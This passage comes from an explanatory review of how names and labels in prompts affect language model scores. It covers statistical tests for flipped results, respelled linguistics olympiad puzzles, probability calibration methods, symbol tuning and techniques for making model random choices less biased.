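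Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are detailed in the first collection and much more generic in the others. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ. Questions in the second and third collections need almost three tool calls on average, so an agent has to choose several renamed tools and pass results between them. The fall "nearly to zero" was also at most 17 percentage points, because no agent had completed more than 17% of these tasks to begin with. Testing the same tools with longer and shorter descriptions would show how much the descriptions matter.

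Uninformative names can be useful when the real ones are unreliable. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) used a benchmark that corrupts lists of tools, sometimes by shuffling the names so that each has the wrong description. Replacing all the names with neutral, position-based ones narrowed the gap in scores between clean and corrupted lists for every model, in several cases by more than half. When the names carry no information, a model has to choose by the description. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better performance, since it could also come from lower scores on the clean lists.

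### Identifiers in working software

Deployed agents also handle names that no one chose for readability. Databases often identify a customer or a message by a long, arbitrary string, which an agent may have to copy from one tool's output into the next call. Anthropic's 2025 guide recommends replacing these strings with readable names or plain numbers, and attributes the resulting gain in precision to Claude inventing fewer details.

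Plain numbers help even though they carry almost no information about a customer, so the benefit can't come mainly from added meaning. It probably comes from "3" being easier to track and copy than a 36-character string. The single letters in the vault game were a similar compromise.

The recommendation rests on engineering experience. Anthropic says most of the guide's advice came from repeatedly improving its internal tools with Claude's help and testing them on tasks modelled on its own work. It held out some tasks to check that the improvements weren't specific to the ones used for tuning. This is better evidence than anecdote, and the tasks are closer to real use than a puzzle is. But the guide's charts show only the combined effect of many changes to a tool, so an engineer can't tell how much the change of identifiers contributed or whether it would help another company's model.

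The guide's advice may not carry over to other models. When a system has many tools, engineers often add the service's name to the beginning or end of each tool's name. Anthropic found that the choice of position noticeably affected its test results and that the effect varied between models, so it advises developers to test naming schemes on their own tasks.

Replacing identifiers also creates a problem, because other software still needs the original string to find the right record. The guide's solution is to let the agent request either a short answer without technical identifiers or a detailed one that includes them. A developer could also keep a table that maps each simple number to the full identifier, so that the model never has to copy the long string.

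## Measuring how much of a score comes from the labels

To find out how much a model's score depends on the names in a test, a researcher can give the model every problem twice, once with the original names and once with new ones. The researcher should look mainly at the problems whose result changes, because a problem that the model solves both times, or fails both times, gives little evidence about the effect of the names.

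### Counting flipped results

If the names made no difference, results would flip only by chance, and about as often in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how lopsided the flips are:

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Here a is the number of problems the model solves only with the original names, and b is the number it solves only with the new ones. Chance rarely produces a z above about 2 or below about −2. When a + b is ten or less, it is better to calculate the exact probability, treating each of these problems as a fair coin toss.

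*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to models of the time. Many of its problems resemble a famous puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cares about discrimination. People must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. They often choose the second option, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

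The researchers gave each model 500 new problems of this type, each with a worked example. In one version the example was the Linda puzzle, and in the other it was a similar puzzle about someone called Bob. GPT-3.5 solved 164 problems only with the Linda example and 18 only with the Bob example:

z = (18 − 164) / √(18 + 164) = −146 / 13.49 ≈ −10.8

Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result. The z-value measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is, since even a tiny loss gives a large z with enough problems. The loss is (164 − 18) / 500, or about 29 percentage points.

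For GPT-4o, 14 problems flipped in one direction and 18 in the other, a difference consistent with chance. But when the prompt also encouraged step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 64 problems only with Linda and 22 only with Bob (z = −4.5).

Two experiments with the same totals can give very different evidence. When Debnath's group renamed everything in 40 Blocksworld puzzles, the number of valid plans fell from 27 to 16. If 11 puzzles went from solved to failed and none went from failed to solved, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 0.1% of the time. If 20 went from solved to failed and 9 from failed to solved, the figure would be about 6%. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each puzzle as well as the totals.

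### What a flip leaves open

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly biased towards the name "Linda", but their two examples differ in much more than the name. In one, Bob is a cyclist who studied environmental science, and the question is whether he works for a renewable energy company.

The order of the options also changes. The correct answer comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. It also comes first in four of the five sets of new problems, as the paper describes them. Unless the researchers shuffled the options, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, even if it ignored the name.

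The same paper includes a cleaner comparison, which replaces a celebrity's name with an ordinary one. A question about Taylor Swift's next tour, for example, becomes one about Lauren's. When the prompt had no worked example, GPT-4o solved 19 of 100 problems only in the version with the ordinary name and 3 only in the version with the celebrity's. Removing a meaningful name can therefore raise a score. The improvement was statistically reliable in 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt.

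Even when only the names change, the paired test can't show whether the old names helped the model or the new ones hindered it. Some results also flip between right and wrong for reasons unrelated to the names, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Running the unchanged problems twice shows how many results flip on their own.

### Controls for difficult labels

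Using several sets of names for each problem helps testers avoid mistaking the quirks of one set for the general effect of renaming. QwQ-32B solved between 5% and 48% of the same block puzzles, depending on which dictionary words replaced the ordinary names. Świechowski and colleagues would have reported a much larger loss if they had tested only dictionary words, and a smaller one if they had tested only random strings. Forty puzzles in five vocabularies give 200 results, but not 200 independent ones, because a puzzle that is hard in one vocabulary will probably be hard in the others. The tester should therefore average the results for each puzzle before calculating how reliable the difference is.

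A tester who replaces "stack" with a string of eight tokens might conclude that the model needed the word's meaning, when it only had trouble with the length. Labels with the same number of tokens as the originals prevent this mistake, and Thimmaiah's group used single-token symbols for a similar reason. But matching the length doesn't make labels equally easy to use. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the names of family and social relations with random runs of four to eight letters, such as "ckxovsaq", which ChatGPT's tokenizer often split into single letters. It then tried meaningless labels of one token each, but the model often treated these as typing errors. Numbered labels such as "r1" worked better than either.

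It also helps to check that the model can copy each label, because otherwise a tester may count a misspelled action as a bad plan. In the game with invented words, Llama 3 could recognise most labels but often couldn't write them exactly. The check should resemble the real task, because a model that can repeat "5GOSZE6r" straight away may still fail to reproduce it after 40 turns.

Finally, the tester can give both versions to people. If they also do worse with the new names, the renaming has made the problem harder in general, so the tester can't attribute the model's whole drop in score to reliance on knowledge instead of reasoning.

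### Taking away the information needed to answer

A more direct way to test whether labels give away the answers is to remove the rules. If a model still scores above chance, either the rest of the prompt must contain clues to the answers or the model must have learned them in training.

This method comes from research on natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several groups of researchers found that programs could often answer correctly after reading only the second sentence. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as by using words like "nobody" more often in contradictions. A high score on the full task was therefore poor evidence that a program had compared the two sentences. Researchers call a test that gives the program only part of the input a partial-input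 baseline.

For a disguised planning puzzle, the tester could show the names of the actions, the starting position and the goal, but not the rules. If a model still wrote valid plans, it would have to be using information from the names or recognising the puzzle. The Leak-Rate, by contrast, measures whether a word influences what a model writes, even when there is no correct answer.

A label isn't necessarily harmless just because a model scores at chance without the rules. The word "attack" contains no information about how to stack blocks, so a model without the rules would fail, but the word could still mislead a model that has them. A score above chance also doesn't prove that the model uses the same clues when it has the full problem, because it might then work out the answer by applying the rules.

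### Language puzzles without their explanations

Bean, Hellsten and colleagues (2024) built this comparison into a benchmark, *LINGOLY*. Its puzzles come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. Solvers don't need any prior knowledge of linguistics or the language. LINGOLY contains 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025).

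Most of the languages have little text online, which makes it less likely that a model already knows them. Bean and colleagues also ask each model the questions without the examples and compare the two scores. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions with the examples and 15% without them. The examples then account for 25 points, and the other 15 come from guessing, knowledge of the language or memorised answers. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) proposes another score for how much a model relies on the context in such puzzles.

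The subtraction can miss some of the effect of prior knowledge. A model may know too little Welsh to translate a sentence unaided, but enough to benefit more from the examples than one that knows no Welsh. To remove this advantage, the researchers would have to change the language itself.

### Respelling a language without breaking the puzzle

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by swapping letters in 82 of the olympiad's puzzles. The grammar stays the same, but the words no longer look like those of the original language. The paper also replaces the language's name with "Language X" and removes clues about where people speak it.

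Random swaps could make a puzzle unsolvable, because grammar often depends on sound. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after the vowels e and i, and "-suz" after o and u. A respelling can exchange these two pairs of vowels if it keeps each pair together. The table shows the result of swapping e with o and i with u. A full respelling would change consonants too.

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
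|---|---|---|
| without a house | evsiz | ovsuz |
| without salt | tuzsuz | tizsiz |

The respelled words still follow the rule, with "-suz" after o and "-siz" after i. If the four vowels changed places at random, the ending might no longer resemble the vowel before it, and the solver would lose an important clue.

Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle. They treated letter combinations like "sh" as units and left some borrowed words alone. In a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many students had started by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box", so a respelling that hid the resemblance would have made the puzzle harder. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

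The researchers made up to six respellings of each puzzle, which gave 5,990 respelled questions alongside 1,005 original ones. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The best models scored about 59% with the original spelling. GPT-5 had the highest score with the new spellings, at 48%. It scored 81% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and about 31% on the hardest.

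Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, using each question's worst result among its respellings. GPT-5's score then fell to 29%, which they take as evidence that its reasoning is brittle. But part of this drop would occur even if spelling had no effect. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly each time would get all six versions right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Asking each question six times in the same spelling would show how much of the drop comes from ordinary inconsistency.

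### Knowledge, memory or strange spelling?

The respelling cost the best models about 11 points. Several further tests help to explain why.

Without the examples needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions and Llama 3.3 70B answered 5%. With new spellings, both scored 2% to 3%. Some answers, such as single digits, are easy to guess. Among the 72% that are harder to guess, GPT-4o's score fell from 7% to 1%. With the original spelling, it had correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without help from the puzzle. The respelling therefore removed nearly all the answers that GPT-4o could give from knowledge alone.

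To check whether models had memorised answers, the researchers tested five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online.

| Model | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 10% | 8% |

All four models did worse after the respelling, although they couldn't have seen the answers, so memorised answers can't be the only cause of the drop. Five puzzles are too few to measure the drop precisely.

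The models' knowledge of the languages is a likely cause of the drop in scores. Averaged across the models, scores fell by 57 to 59 points on puzzles about Japanese, Finnish and Italian. At the two hardest levels, scores generally fell more for languages with more speakers. If strange spelling alone were the cause, we might expect scores to fall just as much for obscure languages.

However, tokenization could also produce this pattern. A tokenizer usually has more whole-word tokens for widely used languages, so respelling splits more of their words into smaller tokens. The researchers tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between the letters of words in the puzzle's language or by giving each character its own token.

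| How the words were split | Original spelling | Respelled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
| One token per character | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone don't explain the loss, since splitting up the words didn't improve either score. But splitting them also removed half or more of the difference between the original and respelled puzzles. The usual tokens may have helped the model with the original spelling, either by making words easier to process or by letting it recognise words it knows. This experiment can't separate these two explanations. Aya's scores were also so low that the result may not apply to stronger models.

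### How much do people lose?

In the human trial, 172 people each attempted one of six easy puzzles. Half of the people saw the original spelling and half saw a new one. They all had degrees, and because they spoke only English, they were unlikely to know the puzzles' languages. They had up to 45 minutes and earned a bonus for good scores.

They averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. After allowing for differences between the puzzles, the researchers estimated a loss of 5.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 12 points, so people may lose almost nothing or about as much as the models. Many participants found the puzzles nearly impossible, and only half did better than random guessing.

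The figures for models on the same six puzzles are also uncertain, because the paper reports an average loss of 8.6 points in its main text but 12.8 in an appendix. It reports a loss of 5.8 points for reasoning models, about the same as for people.

It is unclear why the new spellings were harder for people. Participants spent slightly less time on them, and the researchers suggest that the strange words may have been discouraging. Knowing English may also have helped with some of the original puzzles, such as one with the Latin word "populum", which resembles "population". A loss of a few points therefore doesn't show that a model was using knowledge instead of reasoning. The much larger losses in Japanese and Finnish are harder to explain unless the model was using knowledge.

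### The latest scores

The newest models in the March 2026 version of *LingOly-TOO*, including GPT-5, date from August and September 2025. Models have since become much better at this kind of puzzle. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the new problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury marked its answers by the same rules they use for human contestants, and its score was equivalent to a gold medal.

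The paper reports that some of the strongest models may have known something about the languages, but that this didn't help them significantly. This suggests that such knowledge now matters less, at least for difficult new problems. But one olympiad has only a few problems, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed. The problems also kept their original spelling. Giving Opus 4.8 respelled versions of them would measure directly how much this knowledge helps.

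### What perplexity can diagnose

Perplexity can show whether one set of labels is less familiar to a model than another, but not whether that unfamiliarity caused a wrong answer. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, for example, unfamiliar labels weren't the main cause of the failures.

Looking at each token separately gives more information. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested four small open models that had no post-training. One prompt described "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as ungrammatical, and a second prompt swapped the sentences. A model that knows the rule should find the correct description less surprising, and most of the difference should come from "herself" and "himself". The researchers measured this as

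share = change in perplexity at the key words / total change at all tokens

where the perplexity of a token is 1 divided by its probability, and every change counts as positive.

Prins and colleagues first checked the method on two nonsense sentences, "af doi broiz oos thag plown" and the same sentence with the real word "day" in place of "oos". As expected, the key words caused most of the change. But on a stricter measure, which subtracts the change at a typical token, their contribution was only about 0.6 out of a possible 1. The researchers suggest that the nonsense words are so improbable that one real word nearby can noticeably alter their probabilities.

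In the main tests, the key words mattered more than other words but rarely explained the whole difference. Models could also score well without showing the expected pattern. The researchers infer that models rely partly on unintended cues, and that a high score can therefore exaggerate their linguistic skill.

That inference needs care, because changing one word also affects which words are likely to follow it, even for a model that interprets the sentence perfectly. The choice of measure also matters, particularly with nonsense labels. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its perplexity rises by only about 9. If an improbable token's probability falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001, its perplexity rises by 5,000. A small change in the probability of one piece of "xavirm" can therefore outweigh a large drop in the probability of an ordinary word. Prins and colleagues chose this measure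 to capture such spikes. With logarithms, the fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would count about three times as much as the fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001.

In a planning puzzle, a tester could use these token probabilities to look for copying problems. Suppose the correct next action is "xavirm", which the software splits into "x", "av" and "irm". If no other label starts with the token "x", its probability mainly reflects whether the model has chosen the right action. After "x", a model that can copy the label should assign "av" and "irm" probabilities close to 1. Low probabilities for those two tokens would suggest that the model has trouble copying, and a low probability only for "x" would suggest that it has trouble planning. The tester would need access to the model's probabilities. For a reasoning model, the tester would also have to examine the written reasoning, since the model may have made its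 mistake long before it wrote the final plan.

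## Correcting the bias in labels, scores and training

If labels distort a score, a tester can choose different labels, correct the model's probabilities for each answer, or use a model trained to depend less on names. Tasks that call for a random choice need a separate remedy, because the model's preference for familiar text makes its choice predictable.

### Fresh names for every run

The simplest remedy is to draw new names for every run, as Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues do in the vault game, so that no association consistently favours the same object. They also tie each set of labels and each vault to a run number, so that one model doesn't get more favourable names than another.

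A simplified formula shows what averaging can and can't remove:

score in one run = ability + effect of associations + effect of handling the labels

Suppose associations raise the score by 10 points in half the runs and lower it by 10 in the other half. Over many runs, these effects cancel. But if every label lowers the score by 20 points because it is hard to keep track of, the average falls by 20 points, however many runs there are. Opus 4.8 received new random strings in each of its 40 games and still failed every game. Whatever caused the failures was common to all the strings, so drawing more of them wouldn't have helped.

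Averaging over names may not completely cancel the effects of their associations. If a model solves 90% of puzzles with neutral names, a helpful name can raise its score by at most 10 points, while a misleading one might lower it by 40. The average score across helpful and misleading names would then be lower than the score with neutral names.

The main drawback of averaging over vocabularies is the extra runs it requires, because scores can differ widely between vocabularies, as QwQ-32B's did on the block puzzles. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 20 vocabularies still has a standard error of about 3 points.

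### Dividing out a preference

A tester can also keep the labels and correct the model's probabilities. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) did this for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The prompts gave a few solved examples and then a new question, such as whether a film review was "Positive" or "Negative". Changing only the order of the examples could raise the accuracy of a small GPT-3 from 54% to 93%.

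They traced this to a bias towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end, or common in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common categories, for example, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Contextual calibration replaces the input with text that should carry no information, such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the review was just "N/A". To correct for this bias, the method divides each answer's probability for the real input by its probability for "N/A".

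| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability given "N/A" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First row divided by second | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The model leaned towards "Positive", but less than it did when "N/A" replaced the review, so the review counts as evidence for "Negative". In terms of Bayes' rule, the label probabilities given "N/A" estimate the prior, and dividing by them leaves a measure of how well the review fits each label.

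The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. When the prompt had no examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. The method needs no labelled data and only a few extra calls to the model for each prompt. The gain depends on the choice of empty input. In one test on film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random keystrokes.

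### Several names for one answer

A correct answer can also lose probability to other ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves little probability for "whirlpool bath", and a more common word like "puddle" can score higher.

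Their correction compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:".

score of answer y = log P(y given the question) − log P(y given the generic phrase)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the question made "whirlpool bath" 100 times more likely and "puddle" only twice as likely. The corrected scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 4.6 and 0.7, so "whirlpool bath" ranks first.

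With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions. One possible reason is that some answers are common because they are often right, so removing the prior discards useful information.

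*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from other wordings can't change the answer if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. For example, if those options have 0.55 and 0.30 and everything else has 0.15, giving all of the 0.15 to the second option would only raise it to 0.45. The paper also found that getting models to put more probability on the listed options didn't reliably improve accuracy.

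### When the empty input isn't empty

Contextual calibration depends on an input that favours no answer. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that "N/A" isn't neutral. When they used it to calibrate GPT-J on sentiment tasks, the corrected answers leaned towards "positive".

The subject of a task can bias a model too. GPT-J rated "hate" and "neutral" about equally likely when given random English words. But it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the random words came from a collection of tweets for detecting hate speech, although the two categories were almost equally common in that collection. Fei and colleagues therefore draw random words from the test questions themselves and average the model's label probabilities over 20 such texts. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of tweets.

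| GPT-J's prompt | Uncorrected | Corrected with "N/A" | Corrected with words from the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| Eight examples | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |

Meaningless tokens can give a skewed estimate of a model's bias when a task involves comparing two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied a task where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", they match, so the model is more likely to output "yes". Random words also skewed the estimate, perhaps because the model detected accidental connections between them.

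Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's scores over a batch of real questions and subtract that average. This needs no extra calls to the model, but it works best if the correct answers are balanced across the labels. If 90% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, the average score for "positive" should be high even without bias, and subtracting it could turn correct answers into wrong ones.

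*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, with two possible answers, these methods all compare the model's preference for one answer with a reference point and choose that answer if the preference is higher. They differ in whether the reference point comes from "N/A", random words or a batch of real questions. A tester has to decide what counts as neutral, which is the same difficulty as finding an empty label.

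Tests on newer models haven't settled which correction is best. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared corrections on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Contextual calibration added 11.8 points on yes-or-no arithmetic questions, but it lowered the score of the version without instruction tuning by 9.5 to 14 points on questions with four options. Their own method, which averages over 100 questions with known, balanced answers, raised that version from 59.0% to 87.9% on a reading test. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points, so it had much less bias to remove.

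Bhatt and Ivanova also tried reusing a correction in new settings. The correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases when the model or prompt format changed, and in 22% when the set of questions changed. A tester who changes the labels should therefore probably re-estimate the correction.

### From one answer to a whole plan

All these methods require the tester to list the possible answers, which is rarely practical for a plan. With three blocks, Blocksworld has 18 possible commands, including those that are illegal in the current position. A six-step plan is one of about 34 million sequences, each with its own prior.

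Correcting one action at a time would make the list manageable, but the model's prior changes with every step. It may give "succumb" a higher probability after "attack", for example. The tester would need a neutral version of each half-finished plan, and it isn't clear what that would look like.

In tasks where GPT-3 wrote a short answer in its own words, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because the rest was usually predictable from it. That doesn't hold for a plan, where each action is a new decision. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that earlier methods don't fully account for labels of several tokens, and it calibrates the whole label instead. That could help a model choose between two random strings, but it doesn't solve the problem of a changing prior.

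Reasoning models are harder to correct because they may settle on an answer in their written reasoning. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) therefore turned this reasoning off when they measured answer probabilities in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. Correcting the final probabilities would not fix a mistake made in the reasoning.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Training can reduce a model's dependence on names. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on tasks with arbitrary answer labels. A prompt might show several film reviews marked "foo" or "bar" without saying what the labels meant, so the model had to work out their meaning from the examples to label the next review.

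They trained the models on 22 collections of tasks with about 30,000 labels, including numbers, character combinations and unrelated words. Then they tested the models on 11 other collections, with arbitrary labels not used in this training. The table shows average accuracy when the prompt included instructions. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size (parameters) | Meaningful labels, before | Meaningful labels, after | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after |
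|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

Before this training, the smallest model did no better than guessing with arbitrary labels. Afterwards it did about equally well with arbitrary and meaningful labels, but its score with meaningful ones had fallen by six points. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training may have overridden some of the model's earlier knowledge. The larger models improved with both kinds of label.

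The training also improved performance on kinds of tasks it didn't include. On puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, the smallest model gained 18.2 points and the largest 3.6. The training also raised accuracy by 26 to 34 points when the researchers swapped meaningful labels, so that "positive" meant negative. Average accuracy with swapped labels was still not significantly better than guessing, so the models hadn't fully learned to set aside a familiar meaning.

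Training the largest model for a thousand steps took about six hours on 512 chips. The results predate reasoning models, so they can't show how much a current model would gain. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applied the idea to speech, using names like "alpha" and "beta" for the categories.

### Names that conflict with the rules

Training with neutral names may be too mild. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They moved every name to another option's description, so that "billing" might be paired with a description of technical problems. Then they counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description.

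| Names in the extra training | Follows the moved name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| Original names only | 58.8% | 86.4% |
| Original and neutral names | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Original names, and names moved onto wrong descriptions | 6.8% | 88.0% |

Training on neutral names can teach a model to read the description when the name is useless, but it includes no examples of meaningful names that are wrong. Training on moved names does include them, and here it didn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

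The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question. A model trained with both neutral and moved names followed the wrong name 9% of the time on the kinds of question in its training, but 27% of the time on other kinds. The training had apparently given the descriptions more weight without removing the influence of the names. When Khan and colleagues blocked the connections through which such models read the descriptions, the models went back to following the name 56% to 58% of the time. Laya is tiny by current standards and the questions were synthetic, so larger models may behave differently.

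A reward can also target the step where names cause trouble. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on network problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route. The model reads a description of a network, lists its connections and passes the list to a program that computes the answer. The researchers presented the same networks with ordinary, random, meaningful and mixed names, and rewarded the model for a correct answer and for how closely its list matched the true network.

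With training on worked solutions alone, performance dropped by 15.8% on unfamiliar names and stories. Reward-based training reduced the drop to 7.8%. The second reward helps because it credits the model for reading most of the network correctly even if the final answer is wrong. But the trainer has to know the true network. The program also does the calculation, so the method improves the translation from names to structure more than reasoning about that structure.

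### A network that treats names alike

*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) redesigns the network so that renaming symbols can't affect it. The model makes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In the copy for "a", every "a" carries a mark meaning "this symbol", and all the other interchangeable symbols share a mark meaning "another symbol". The model processes every copy the same way and averages them. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies, which doesn't affect the average, so the model gives the same answer with the new names.

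In tests of small models on logic formulas, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 41.6% when the symbols in the training data always appeared in the same order. Randomly renaming the symbols during training brought accuracy back to 93.9%, although it doesn't guarantee consistent answers. A new design reached 98.0%.

Inconsistent answers can all be correct, because a formula can have several correct solutions. With five symbols, almost every renaming led GPT-5.2 to a different solution, even after the researchers translated the names back, but it still solved 99.7% of these problems. It was less accurate on formulas about events over time, where it scored 86.8% and the new design scored 98.2%.

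The design needs more computation for every added symbol, and Işık and Li tested it with at most ten. It also can't produce a name that isn't in the input. Someone has to specify which symbols are interchangeable. This is easy in logic but harder in ordinary text, where most names mean something.

### Random strings written by a model

Some tasks require a model to choose at random. Gu and colleagues told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and B about 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who knew this could succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a uniformly random guard.

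Post-training may make the bias worse. When asked for a random digit, the base version of OLMo 3 gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the reasoning version gave a single digit 69%. Changing the temperature (the randomness setting) didn't solve the problem.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) proposed having the model write a random string and then use it to choose between options. One way is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. For a coin flip with the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could mean tails.

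Adding many character codes together can hide a bias in each one. If each code independently has a 75% chance of being odd, the sum of ten codes is odd 49.95% of the time.

Misaki and Akiba measured the distance between the models' choices and the requested probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. For DeepSeek-R1, the distance fell from 0.036 to 0.003 on fair coin flips, and from 0.138 to 0.018 on a choice between nine options with unequal probabilities. Results improved for almost every model and task, though QwQ-32B became slightly worse at fair coin flips.

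The strings are far from random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models. All six clearly favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and characters that are the same every time add no randomness, however long the string is.

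Their remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. A position counts as 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code, and as 0 otherwise. Comparing "K7m" with "P2x" gives 010, which is 2 in binary. Dividing by the 8 possible values gives 0.25, which the model converts into the kind of random value the task requires.

If the same characters are common in both strings, neither string is more likely to have the higher code, so much of the bias cancels. But ties count as 0, which leaves a small bias. With only 29 characters, on average at least one comparison in 29 is a tie, so the chance of a 1 is at most 48.3%. The method also assumes that the two strings are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes both in the same reply.

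The method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because the tests required values on a continuous scale, whereas Misaki and Akiba designed theirs mainly for choosing between listed options.

When a model can use outside software, a random number generator is simpler and more reliable. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could often convert a supplied random number into the kind of value requested, even though they couldn't produce good random numbers themselves. A tester who wants random labels should also use a program to generate them, because a model asked for forty random strings may begin many of them with the same characters.
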